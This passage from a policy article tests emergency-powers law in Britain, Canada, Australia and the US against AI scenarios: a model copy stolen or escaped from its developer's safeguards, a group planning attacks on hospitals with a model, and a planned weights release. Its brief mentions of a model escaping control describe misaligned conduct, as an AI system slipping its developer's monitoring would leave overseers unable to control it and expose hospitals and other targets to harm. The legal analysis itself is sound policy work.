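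An independent test can also go against the government. In June, a second laboratory might have confirmed Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same things. British ministers also can't count on getting such a test. LBC cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld a later model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI and gave it only to vetted American organisations.

#### A system outside its developer's control

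Losing control of a copy of the model makes the biggest difference. OpenAI's refusals, filters and monitoring would no longer protect anyone from that copy, so a British minister could point to a dangerous model without reliable safeguards. That would be enough for the narrower "situation" argument, but the regulations would have to protect likely targets, such as hospitals and power companies, rather than rely on an order to OpenAI.

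In Canada, the answer would depend on how the copy got out. If it escaped through a mistake, the cabinet could call that an accident. If a foreign intelligence service stole it, the theft could be espionage, but Canada's definition covers only espionage that is against Canada or harms its interests. The victim here would be an American company. Theft by a gang that wanted money might fit neither category, even if the model was most likely to be used in that case.

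Australia's Prime Minister would still have to consider how likely serious harm was. A theft by people who had attacked hospitals before would probably make it likely enough, but an escaped copy doing nothing on a forgotten server might not.

A proposal in California would let officials act slightly earlier. On 16 November, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended that officials be able to halt a model if there is compelling evidence of either an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The second ground does not require imminence, so a badly guarded model could qualify before any copy got out. The recommendation is not binding and would need the legislature's approval.

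#### A named target

The Cato Institute reports that an employee of one laboratory speculated at an AI conference in October that swarms of agents could take hospital systems offline. The employee described a kind of victim but was still making a forecast. Suppose instead that the police find messages in which a group plans to use Astra against hospitals across the north-west of England, without saying when.

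The British definition would then be much easier to meet. The group's plan would be a situation that threatens serious damage, and the Belmarsh ruling suggests that judges would not insist on a date. But knowing the target also makes ordinary law more effective. The police could arrest the group's members, OpenAI could close their accounts, and the hospitals could disconnect vulnerable systems. So the situation might meet the definition of an emergency but still fail the last-resort condition.

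Canada's cabinet would have to consider the group's motive if the target were Canadian. An attack for a political, religious or ideological objective could be a threat to national security, but an attack for ransom probably could not, even if the same number of patients died. IEEPA's test depends on where the attackers are, so a foreign group would qualify. The president could probably act under the emergency declared in 2015.

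#### A date

Astra had a release date, 3 September, but that alone did not make the release an emergency. A date shows that an event is "about to occur", but the event must also threaten serious damage, and OpenAI was releasing a guarded service that it could switch off. If the company had planned to publish Astra's weights that day, the situation would probably have counted as an emergency under British law, at least until publication.

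Canada's answer would stay the same, because deliberately publishing a model is not an accident. In Australia, the date would make the publication certain, but the Prime Minister would still have to judge whether serious harm was likely to follow. The US president could not rely on IEEPA merely because an American company had set a date to publish its own work, although he could try to restrict foreign access to it. Export controls might help little after publication, because they have traditionally not applied to most publicly available software.
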